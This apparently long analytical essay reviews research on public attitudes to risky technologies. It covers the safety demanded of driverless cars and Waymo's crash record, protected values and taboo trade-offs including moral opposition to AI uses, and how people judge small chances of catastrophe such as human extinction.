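In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more of driverless cars. This is only weak evidence that one causes the other, because they answered both questions on a 100-point scale and some people may simply prefer high numbers. The later experiment tested the link better by having half the participants first read about people's tendency to think they are better than average. This lowered their estimate of their own rank from 73 to 61 and made them less demanding of human drivers, but their demands of driverless cars did not reliably change. Overconfidence may make people reluctant to let a car drive for them, but on this evidence it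 isn't the main reason they want machines to be so safe.

### Why the machine has to be safer than a taxi driver

The comparison with taxi drivers supports the same conclusion. People were less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe stranger, even though their opinion of their own driving should make them equally reluctant to ride with either. Shariff and colleagues call this difference algorithm aversion, but the term doesn't explain why it occurs.

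The term "algorithm aversion" comes from experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in which people chose whether to stake money on forecasts by a human or by a statistical algorithm. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast, mistakes included, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Shariff and colleagues didn't show their participants any mistakes, so the participants' answers can't confirm that this explains attitudes to self-driving cars, though some may have remembered a crash from the news.

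Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make estimates and forecasts, including how popular songs would become, and then gave them advice. People relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This effect, which the researchers call algorithm appreciation, was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own, and among people with experience of forecasting. The two sets of findings are compatible, because someone who takes advice about a song keeps the final decision, has little to lose and may never see the algorithm fail, while a passenger in a driverless car has handed over the decision and could die.

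Some people also prefer driverless cars to human drivers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a finding that pedestrians and cyclists, who are harmed by drivers' errors, viewed driverless cars more favourably than drivers did. It also notes that researchers usually ask people how dangerous they find the machines, but seldom ask how dangerous they find the human drivers around them.

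Trust is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. The students rated their trust in the human at 6.4 out of 10 and in the car at 5.4, and found the car's risk less acceptable. They also feared the car much more. In the statistical analysis, lower trust, but not fear, accounted for the lower acceptance of risk. A study of 273 Korean students gave the same result, except that fear mattered more than trust for their willingness to ride.

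These analyses depend on correlations between answers, so they can't show that distrust was the cause. Distrust is also ambiguous, since a student who trusts the car less may simply not believe it is equally safe.

Another 120 Korean students imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They were about as willing to ride in it as the earlier students had been to ride with a human driver, although they still felt more fear. Liu and colleagues see this as support for a multiple of four to five. The support is weak because they tested no other level of improvement, and students might have been just as willing to ride in a taxi twice as safe.

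Betrayal aversion is an especially strong reaction to harm from something that is supposed to protect people. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which people awarded fire victims more punitive damages when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. If the harm is as bad as the disease, the vaccine they chose leaves them with about twice the risk (2% against 1.01%). Companies advertise driverless cars as a way to prevent deaths, so a fatal crash may also seem like a betrayal, but this is a conjecture because the experiments did not test reactions to cars.

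Loss of control may matter as well. In a 2026 survey by the University of Texas at Austin, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take over a driverless car if something went wrong. The desire for control better explains why people would rather drive themselves. It can't explain why they prefer a human taxi driver, since taxi passengers don't control the car either.

### The case for early deployment

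Demanding near-perfect safety could lead to more deaths. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy institute, modelled the effects of introducing driverless cars at different levels of safety. In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and improve with the miles they cover until they are about 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million American lives. In another, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars go on sale in 2040. People then adopt them faster, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

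The model is less useful for predicting how the public would react to early crashes. Suppose that in the country with 40,000 road deaths, cars that are 10% safer do 5% of the driving, which saves 200 lives a year. A mature fleet that is 90% safer and does 80% of the driving would save 28,800. If a backlash against the early cars delayed the mature fleet by one year, the lives lost would equal what the early cars would save directly in 144 years. By the same arithmetic, early cars that brought the mature fleet forward by a year would save far more lives that way than they saved directly. The argument for early deployment therefore depends mostly on whether it speeds up the technology or provokes people into stopping it.

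Kalra accepted this. She thought a major backlash might lead to the greatest loss of life, and that the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

### Reasons to want more than a better average

An average accident rate also leaves out some things that a reasonable person might care about, such as the risk that many machines fail together. A tired driver endangers the people near one car, but a software fault can affect a whole fleet. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), American regulators opened an investigation on 6 November 2026 into 2,895 vehicles run by Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. The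 cars had reportedly passed school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Shared software should also allow every car to be corrected at once, but most of these incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a fix.

The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) also argue that a standard of "as safe as current systems" can lead people to overlook dangers that those systems never had. A good record in ordinary traffic is limited evidence about a rare fault that could affect thousands of cars on the same day.

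The school bus cases also raise the question of who should be held responsible. In Austin, one of the cars stopped behind a bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. When a human driver does this, the police know whom to punish. Here the software, the operator and the company's procedures may all have contributed, and a low crash rate doesn't determine which of them is responsible.

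A fleet could also reduce total deaths while increasing the danger to cyclists. A safety standard could require an improvement for each group of road users as well as for the total, but regulators would then need reliable data on each group.

### The robotaxi record by 2026

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide the best independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers read the crash reports and counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval: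 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

Waymo reports similar results over a longer distance. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than it estimates human drivers would have had. They had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 estimated for human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

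An 81% or 82% reduction makes the cars more than five times as safe on this measure. That is higher than the multiples for injury in both the Korean and Chinese surveys.

The IIHS data show much less about deaths. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over those 50 million miles. They were in none, but cars no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that a reliable comparison could take billions of miles. Companies can't cover that distance until many people use the cars, so the public has to accept them before the best evidence exists.

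The comparison has other limits. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and about the same in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had only three crashes involving cyclists, too few to tell whether the risk to cyclists had fallen or risen, but Waymo's larger dataset shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

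These results also can't be extended to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. Teoh and colleagues add that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The results therefore don't directly show whether a careful driver would be safer in the car.

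### Public reaction

Driverless cars are not yet widely accepted, despite their record. In May, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 American adults to compare a car driven by an average person with a driverless one; 61% favoured the human driver and 11% the driverless car. A Gallup poll reported by UPI in April found that about 19% would own or lease a driverless car. In a 2025 American Automobile Association (AAA) survey described by Kelley Blue Book, 13% said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier but below the 15% of 2022.

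Few of these people can be judging from experience. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that more than nine in ten had never ridden in one. Most know the cars mainly through the news, where single accidents can matter more than accident rates. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and end both companies' programmes. In AAA polls, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car was 63% in late 2017 and 73% in April 2018, shortly after the Uber crash. The timing suggests a connection, though two polls aren't enough to establish one.

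People can also react strongly when nobody is hurt. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymo cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night without crashing, but some stopped at junctions because requests for human help came in faster than staff could answer them. A city supervisor called for a hearing. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026), contrasts this reaction with the lack of news coverage for the roughly 115 Americans who die in crashes with human drivers on an average day.

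Slotkin is right that the coverage was out of proportion to the harm. But the stalled cars showed one way a whole fleet can fail at once, which would not have appeared in a crash rate. His title also overstates what people demand. The Chinese and Korean participants would have accepted some deaths from self-driving cars, but wanted about a fivefold improvement.

Waymo appears to have achieved that improvement for injuries, yet far more Americans still favour the human driver. The multiples for required safety come from surveys in China and South Korea, so they may not apply to Americans in 2026. People may also not know Waymo's record, or may not believe figures that depend on a company's own mileage reports. Researchers could separate these last two possibilities by showing some participants the record, then asking whether they believe it and whether they would ride.

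## When people refuse to trade one value against another

In the Chinese and Korean surveys on driverless cars, participants judged how many deaths a year they could accept. On other subjects, many people won't name any acceptable rate. They say that people must not cut down an old forest or sell a child, whatever anyone offers in return. If they mean this literally, no improvement in a technology's safety or price could change their minds.

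### Protected values

Psychologists call a value protected when a person says it may not be traded for any amount of another good. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such values come from deontological rules about action. People care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, review evidence that protected values are rules about actions rather than goals. People who hold a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would not affect the share price or any tree. They often say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. They are also less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save several others. These responses are consistent with the rule "do not destroy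 forests", but not with the goal of having as much forest as possible.

Refusals to trade one value against another cause trouble for cost-benefit analysis, which needs a rate of exchange between goods. If 999 people would each pay $20 to save a forest and one person says its value is infinite, the average value is infinite too. If a second person says the same about the hospital the money would otherwise fund, the analysis can't produce a decision.

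Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite value is a coherent idea. Suppose losing a forest would be infinitely bad. A one-in-a-million chance of losing it would then be as bad as losing it for certain, because a millionth of infinity is still infinity. Anyone who believed this would have to spend everything they had on fire prevention.

### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Some people are also offended when others even consider such a trade. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as too important to compare with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, such as one life and another.

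Tetlock and colleagues argue that people resist some comparisons because making them damages the relationship concerned. A father who works out what price he would take for his daughter has already failed as a father, even if he turns down every offer. The difficulty of comparing unlike things is a weaker explanation, since shoppers compare unlike goods all the time without shame. From their argument, Tetlock and colleagues predicted that observers would feel moral outrage at anyone who considered a taboo trade-off, and more outrage the longer that person thought about it. They also predicted "moral cleansing", in which people who have merely thought about such a trade-off do something to reaffirm the value.

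In one of their experiments, participants read about a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two dying boys. Participants condemned him for thinking at length about the taboo choice, even when he finally saved the boy, but admired him for thinking at length about the tragic one. Those who had read about the taboo choice were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, which fits the prediction about cleansing.

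The million dollars could also have saved lives if the hospital had spent it on better equipment and doctors, so the two versions differ partly in how they are described. Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. A minister who says that a cheaper safety standard "saves £50 million" can expect outrage, but may avoid it by saying that the same standard "frees £50 million for cancer treatment".

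### How absolute the refusals are

Baron and Leshner suspected that many absolute statements are careless generalisations, like agreeing that all apples are red before remembering the green ones. In the first of seven experiments, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions and asked whether each was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. She then asked them to think of benefits that would make the action acceptable.

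| Action | Never acceptable | Of those who said "never", could think of an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Dumping a factory's rubbish in a river | 90% | 40% |
| Building a water system with lead in the pipes | 88% | 39% |
| Taking dying patients' organs without consent | 64% | 59% |
| Cutting down an old-growth forest | 58% | 69% |
| Buying clothes sewn by young children | 36% | 71% |
| Eating tuna when the boats kill many dolphins | 28% | 79% |
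| All 13 actions | 57% | 53% |

The students could think of an exception to about half of their absolute answers, but they withdrew only about 10% of those answers. Some may have thought the exception too far-fetched to count.

In the second experiment, 50 people judged a similar list of actions online and could tick several conditions under which each would be acceptable. They ticked "I cannot imagine any situations in which this is acceptable" in only 38% of cases. They accepted the action in 30% of cases if it would save a human life, but in only 11% if it would bring economic benefits. Tetlock's distinction between tragic and taboo trade-offs would predict this difference.

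In later experiments in the series, people were less likely to express a protected value when the harm was small or improbable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that protected values are infinite, because then the size and probability of the harm shouldn't matter. When two protected values conflicted, people chose between them much as they chose between ordinary values, though they tended to think that such conflicts never happen in real life.

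Other researchers got different results when they changed how they asked. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules influenced whether people approved of a harmful decision when they judged it alone. When people saw both options together, they judged by the total harm, and it no longer mattered whether the harm was done or allowed. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two measures of how much people with protected values care about quantity. One measure replicated the earlier finding that they care less than other people do, while the other suggested that they care more.

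None of this shows that the refusals are insincere. A person may also have a practical reason to treat a rule as absolute. Baron and Leshner mention an old utilitarian argument about terrorism. Most political terrorists have believed that their cause justified an exception to the rule against killing, and nearly all of them were wrong. Someone who knows this will do better if she never makes an exception, even when one seems justified. Her survey answers would make her seem to ignore consequences, even though she keeps the rule because of them.

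### Omission bias

Protected values mostly forbid acts, and people who hold them tend to show more omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. The best-known demonstration of this bias is Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked participants to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

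If the flu killed 10 in 10,000 children, anyone who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept a vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9, and the average limit among these reluctant participants was about 5. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 7 in 10,000 and accept the higher risk from the flu. Among a million children, that choice would lead to 300 more deaths. Participants showed the same reluctance when they imagined deciding for many children as a policymaker.

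Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) disputed both the finding of omission bias in vaccination decisions and the name. When they made the risks of the disease and the vaccine equal, a clear majority of their 103 students and 192 other adults chose to vaccinate. They argued that the questions in earlier studies had made people seem more reluctant than they were. In their data, people chose whichever option they expected to regret less if it went badly, which for some was vaccinating and for others was not. Baron and Ritov responded in 2004 with new experiments, in which they found the bias again.

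Evidence from other kinds of decision is also mixed. In environmental cases, *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* linked protected values to a preference for action, because people more often felt obliged to protect nature than forbidden to interfere with it. Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman (2022) combined 21 samples and estimated an average omission bias of a little under half a standard deviation. The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and they found some signs that journals had favoured positive results. People seem to blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions, but it is much less certain that most parents would refuse the safer option for their child.

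### Objecting to a comparison

People can accept two policies and still object to an experiment that compares them. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Michelle Meyer and her colleagues described a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that he had the checklist printed on every doctor's badge, and others that he had it put up on posters. A third group read that he randomly assigned patients to be treated by doctors with the badges or in rooms with the posters, to find out which saved more lives. Participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy.

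Meyer and her colleagues found this pattern in many of the cases they tried, in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. The cases covered nine subjects, including the design of driverless cars. People with more education or scientific knowledge objected just as much. If the objection leads a director to impose the badges on everyone, the director may never learn that posters would have saved more patients.

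Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that the averages could mislead. Suppose that half the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 2, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 3.5. An experiment includes both policies, so each person might reasonably rate it 2, the same as the policy they dislike. The experiment would average 2 and look much worse than either policy, although nobody objects to experiments as such. In their own studies of companies' experiments, people didn't dislike an experiment more than the worst policy it contained.

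To settle the matter, each person has to rate both policies and the experiment. Patrick Heck, Christopher Chabris, Duncan Watts and Meyer did this in 2020, in five studies with 1,955 participants. Many people still disapproved of an experiment while approving of both policies in it. The reply is right that the original comparison was flawed, but the flaw doesn't explain the whole effect. Some objectors may think the director should already know which policy works, and others may think he needs patients' consent to treat them differently. Meyer and her colleagues found some support for both explanations, but neither accounted for all the objections.

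### Genetically modified food

*Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a survey of Americans in which 64% opposed genetically modified food. Of these opponents, 71%, or about 45% of the whole sample, also agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. Agreement with this one statement distinguished absolute opponents from other opponents. The absolute opponents felt more disgust than other people did at the thought of eating such food. Disgust also predicted support for legal restrictions, even after the researchers controlled for how risky and beneficial people thought the food was. Scott and colleagues concluded that evidence about safety would have little effect on many opponents.

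Edward Royzman and his colleagues replied in 2020, in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, that the questions overstated how absolute opposition to modified food is. The key statement requires people to suppose that the risks might be tiny and the benefits huge. Someone who believes that modified food causes cancer may not accept this, and may agree with the statement because it is the strongest one available. The researchers then record a fear about health as a moral absolute. On this view, many opponents care about consequences and expect them to be bad.

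Baron and Leshner's results give this reply some support, since people qualified many of their absolute answers when offered other options. But the student participants stood by most of their absolute answers even after thinking of an exception. The 45% is best read as the share of Americans who would endorse an absolute ban in a survey. Fewer would probably still want the ban if they were convinced that the food was safe and useful, but a single question can't show how many fewer.

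### Uses of AI

Inbar and other researchers have since put similar questions to Americans about AI. In *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, De Mello and colleagues (2026) report that most opponents said their view would not change even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Opponents made up 6% to 44% of participants, depending on the use, according to the preprint's abstract. If most opponents of each use held this view, then between 22% and 44% of all participants rejected the least popular use whatever its consequences, and between 3% and 6% rejected the most popular. An earlier version of the abstract lists AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI as uses that most opponents rejected regardless of risks and benefits.

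Royzman's objection applies here too, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous may be unable to suppose that it is safe. Most of the people who moralised AI also gave practical reasons for opposing it. De Mello and colleagues think these people feel first and find reasons afterwards, as Haidt would predict, but the practical reasons could equally be why they oppose AI.

Their behavioural evidence is stronger. They invited participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. The attitude therefore lasts, and people who hold it more strongly tend to give up a benefit, though people who distrust AI for practical reasons would also avoid it.

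Simon Friis and James Riley, of Harvard Business School, tested more directly whether better performance reduces opposition. They had 2,357 American adults each rate a sample drawn from 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it was in 2025 and then with AI that was better and cheaper than a human worker. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. According to the abstract of their paper, reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), 12% of occupations stayed off-limits on moral grounds. These occupations include clergy, childcare workers and therapists. All three figures are shares of occupations, so they don't show how many people object on principle, or whether a person who finds AI priests repugnant would also reject AI in other jobs.

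When people explain themselves in their own words, appeals to principle are less common. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025), 197 people each judged five of ten possible uses of AI. They said whether the technology should be developed, why, and what would change their minds. A language model then classified their reasons as cost-benefit, rule-based, both or neither, and the researchers checked its classifications against 100 answers sorted by people.

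Cost-benefit reasoning was more common overall than rule-based reasoning, appearing in 91% of the reasons about AI for IT support and 93% of those about a meal-planning app. Rule-based reasoning was most common for an AI primary school teacher (30%) and an AI lawyer (22%), which were also the two least popular uses. About 38% of participants wanted the AI teacher to be developed and 52% wanted the AI lawyer, compared with 83% for IT support.

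These are shares of explanations, and one explanation could contain both kinds of reasoning. The two kinds are also hard to tell apart. Mun and colleagues give "human interaction is better" as an example of rule-based reasoning, but a parent who says this may mean that children learn more from a human teacher. Almost everyone named something that would change their mind, but they did so by completing a sentence that began with the opposite verdict. This encouraged them to find a condition, much as Leshner had encouraged her students to find exceptions, so their answers may not contradict the finding that most opponents are immovable.

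*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach, examining what people see in a use of AI besides its risks and benefits. In the study, 589 American adults judged samples from a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI. They marked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

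Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the variance in average acceptability across the 100 items, and adding the other three qualities raised this to 91.4%. Unnaturalness had a large effect on the ratings of uses by organisations, with a coefficient of −2.62. If the share of people who call such a use unnatural rises from 20% to 60%, and nothing else changes, the predicted rating falls by about one point (0.4 × 2.62).

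Some of this accuracy may come from people who dislike a use and tick every bad quality. To check, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ticks of people who accepted each use with the ticks of those who rejected it, giving both groups equal weight. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the variance. This still suggests that people judge more than risk and benefit, but the researchers do not report how many people weigh drawbacks against benefits and how many refuse to. Someone who ticks "unnatural" may treat it as one drawback among several and accept the use if the benefit is large enough.

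Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans to rate from 1 to 5 whether the benefits of legal AI outweighed its risks. Participants first read about a dispute in which a landlord and a tenant both take advice from AI and an AI then settles the case without a human judge. The average ratings were 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for settling the case, slightly favouring the benefits. People most often worried about errors, but the lack of a human element came second for settling cases and third for advice. One respondent wrote that human communication "will always beat AI", while others would accept the system if lawyers supervised it.

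That survey does not count absolute refusals either. Its scale compares benefits with risks, so a person who thinks that only a human may judge another human cannot express that view on it. That person would probably choose a low number, as would someone who only expects many errors.

The opposite problem affects questions that mention no benefits. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking whether people agree, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone might agree because she expects the machines to kill more civilians, rather than on principle. The paper notes that separating these reasons would require questions that vary civilian harm and performance.

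The machine's role can also change how often people appeal to principle. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compared AI that makes moral decisions with AI that checks whether people follow existing moral rules. In their explanations, 52% of those who judged the decision-making AI said that moral matters need humans, compared with 33% of those who judged the checking AI. A belief that morality is for humans alone should apply to both roles, so at least some people's objection is narrower than the reason they give.

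In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) describe an experiment that comes closer to counting people who refuse any exchange. They registered it in May 2026 with a planned sample of 1,500 American adults, but the registration reports no results. Each participant considers either autonomous weapons or AI judges, and the AI either acts alone or has a human who can overrule it. Participants first say whether they would accept the AI if it performed exactly as well as people. They then see improvements of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% in performance, in equal treatment and in cost, and those who still refuse see larger ones, up to 100%. The study classifies anyone who refuses every improvement in all three areas as a "never-switcher".

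Participants can also raise or lower a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against such uses of AI, and larger changes reduce their own bonus more. Doubling the donation costs 75 cents, but only one randomly chosen participant's decision takes effect, so the expected cost is about a twentieth of a cent.

Someone who never switches might still accept an improvement larger than 100%, or might not believe the figures. Comparing the two kinds of AI should be more informative. If far fewer people refuse outright when a human can overrule the machine, then those who refuse are protecting the human's role in the decision, which a government could keep while still using AI.

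## How people judge small chances of catastrophe

When a technology brings a chance of catastrophe, people have to judge both how bad the catastrophe would be and how large a chance of it they would accept. An expected-value calculation multiplies severity by probability, but how bad people think a catastrophe would be may be a poor guide to the chance they would accept. Someone who believes human extinction would be the worst thing that could ever happen might accept a one-in-a-billion chance of it in return for a cure for cancer, while someone who thinks it only a little worse than a world war might refuse any chance at all.

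### How bad extinction would be

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two, but he thought the difference between the last two was greater.

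Parfit's claim that the step from near-extinction to extinction is worse than the step from peace to near-extinction depends on counting more than deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds only 80 million. But extinction also prevents the births of everyone who would have lived after a recovery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity could have 10¹⁶ future lives or more. If those lives count as much as present ones, killing the last 1% is over a million times worse than killing the first 99%.

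This conclusion depends on the premise that bringing happy people into existence makes the world better. Someone who rejects that premise can disagree with Parfit without getting the numbers wrong.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about what most people would say. They replaced the nuclear war with an unnamed catastrophe, and the 99% with 80% to make a recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which gap was greater. They were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the gap between 80% and 100%.

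They also wrote four other versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it made people sterile without killing them. In the third, they reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everybody died. In the fourth, they told participants that any survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

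| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking*

The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students, and each person saw one version. In the basic version, most people in all three groups answered as Parfit had predicted. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, though the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample (p = 0.059). Schubert and colleagues think the victims' deaths dominate people's attention in the basic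 version, which would explain these differences.

The reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. This comparison leaves out people who gave an unexpected ranking, which could have distorted it because slightly more of them had read the reminder. With everyone included, the share still doubles, from 19% to 39% in Britain and from 16% to 33% in the United States. Many people evidently hadn't thought about future generations until they read the reminder.

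Even so, half of the British participants and most of the Americans kept to the other answer after reading the reminder. They may not think unborn people count. In a separate survey, 183 Americans rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, since it put the long-term consequences in bold.

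Promising a very good future raised the share further, which suggests that people care about what kind of future extinction would prevent. The version with this promise also guaranteed the recovery and mentioned the loss of all human knowledge and culture, so the quality of the future may not explain the whole increase.

Schubert and colleagues gave two of the versions to 71 people who considered reducing the risk of extinction or similar disasters the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, and 95% did in the version where the future was very good. The researchers suggest that this belief may lead people to work on the problem. Working on the problem may also lead people to the belief, since the researchers recruited participants through a newsletter and online groups where Parfit's argument is probably well known.

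People can reject Parfit's view and still want to prevent extinction. In the survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and participants' average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.01 out of 7. They also rated work to reduce the risk as somewhat more important to fund than areas such as education and health care (5.43, where 4 is the midpoint). Parfit's question measures how much worse extinction seems than another enormous disaster, and someone who thinks both are terrible may want the government to prevent both.

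### When the numbers have little effect

Parfit's comparison presents the percentages side by side, but people who see only one number often respond in much the same way whatever its size. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, the failure of judgments to rise in proportion to the number of lives at stake or the probability of harm.

In the best-known demonstration, published in 1993, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The nets would save 2,000 birds a year in one version, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in a third. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by a tenth.

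One explanation is that people picture a single bird covered in oil and pay according to how they feel about it. However, the questionnaire may have contributed to the result, because it also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, which all sound small. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody knowingly valued 200,000 birds the same as 2,000.

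Probability can have little effect on how people respond to a risk. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The median offer to avoid losing the money was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the median offers were $7 and $10. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on an outcome that arouses strong feelings and give little weight to how likely it is.

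People can also treat a small chance as zero, as many do when they decline flood insurance. Researchers therefore can't easily predict from these experiments whether the public will worry too much or too little about a rare catastrophe. The experiments do show that a survey needs to ask about more than one probability. If 80% of people object to a 5% chance of disaster, a researcher has to ask other people about a 0.05% chance to learn whether the 5% mattered.

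### Compton's three in a million

Scientists have occasionally had to decide what chance of destroying the world is small enough to accept. During the Second World War, some physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might set off a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. They could not test this by experiment, because such a reaction would have killed everyone.

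In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in *The American Weekly* that Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory, had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of vaporising the earth were more than about three in a million. She reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower and the work continued. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* treats the limit as probably genuine, because Compton never disputed the article before he died in 1962.

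His silence is weak evidence, because people often leave mistakes in magazines uncorrected. Buck also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that rules out accepting even a three-in-a-million chance.

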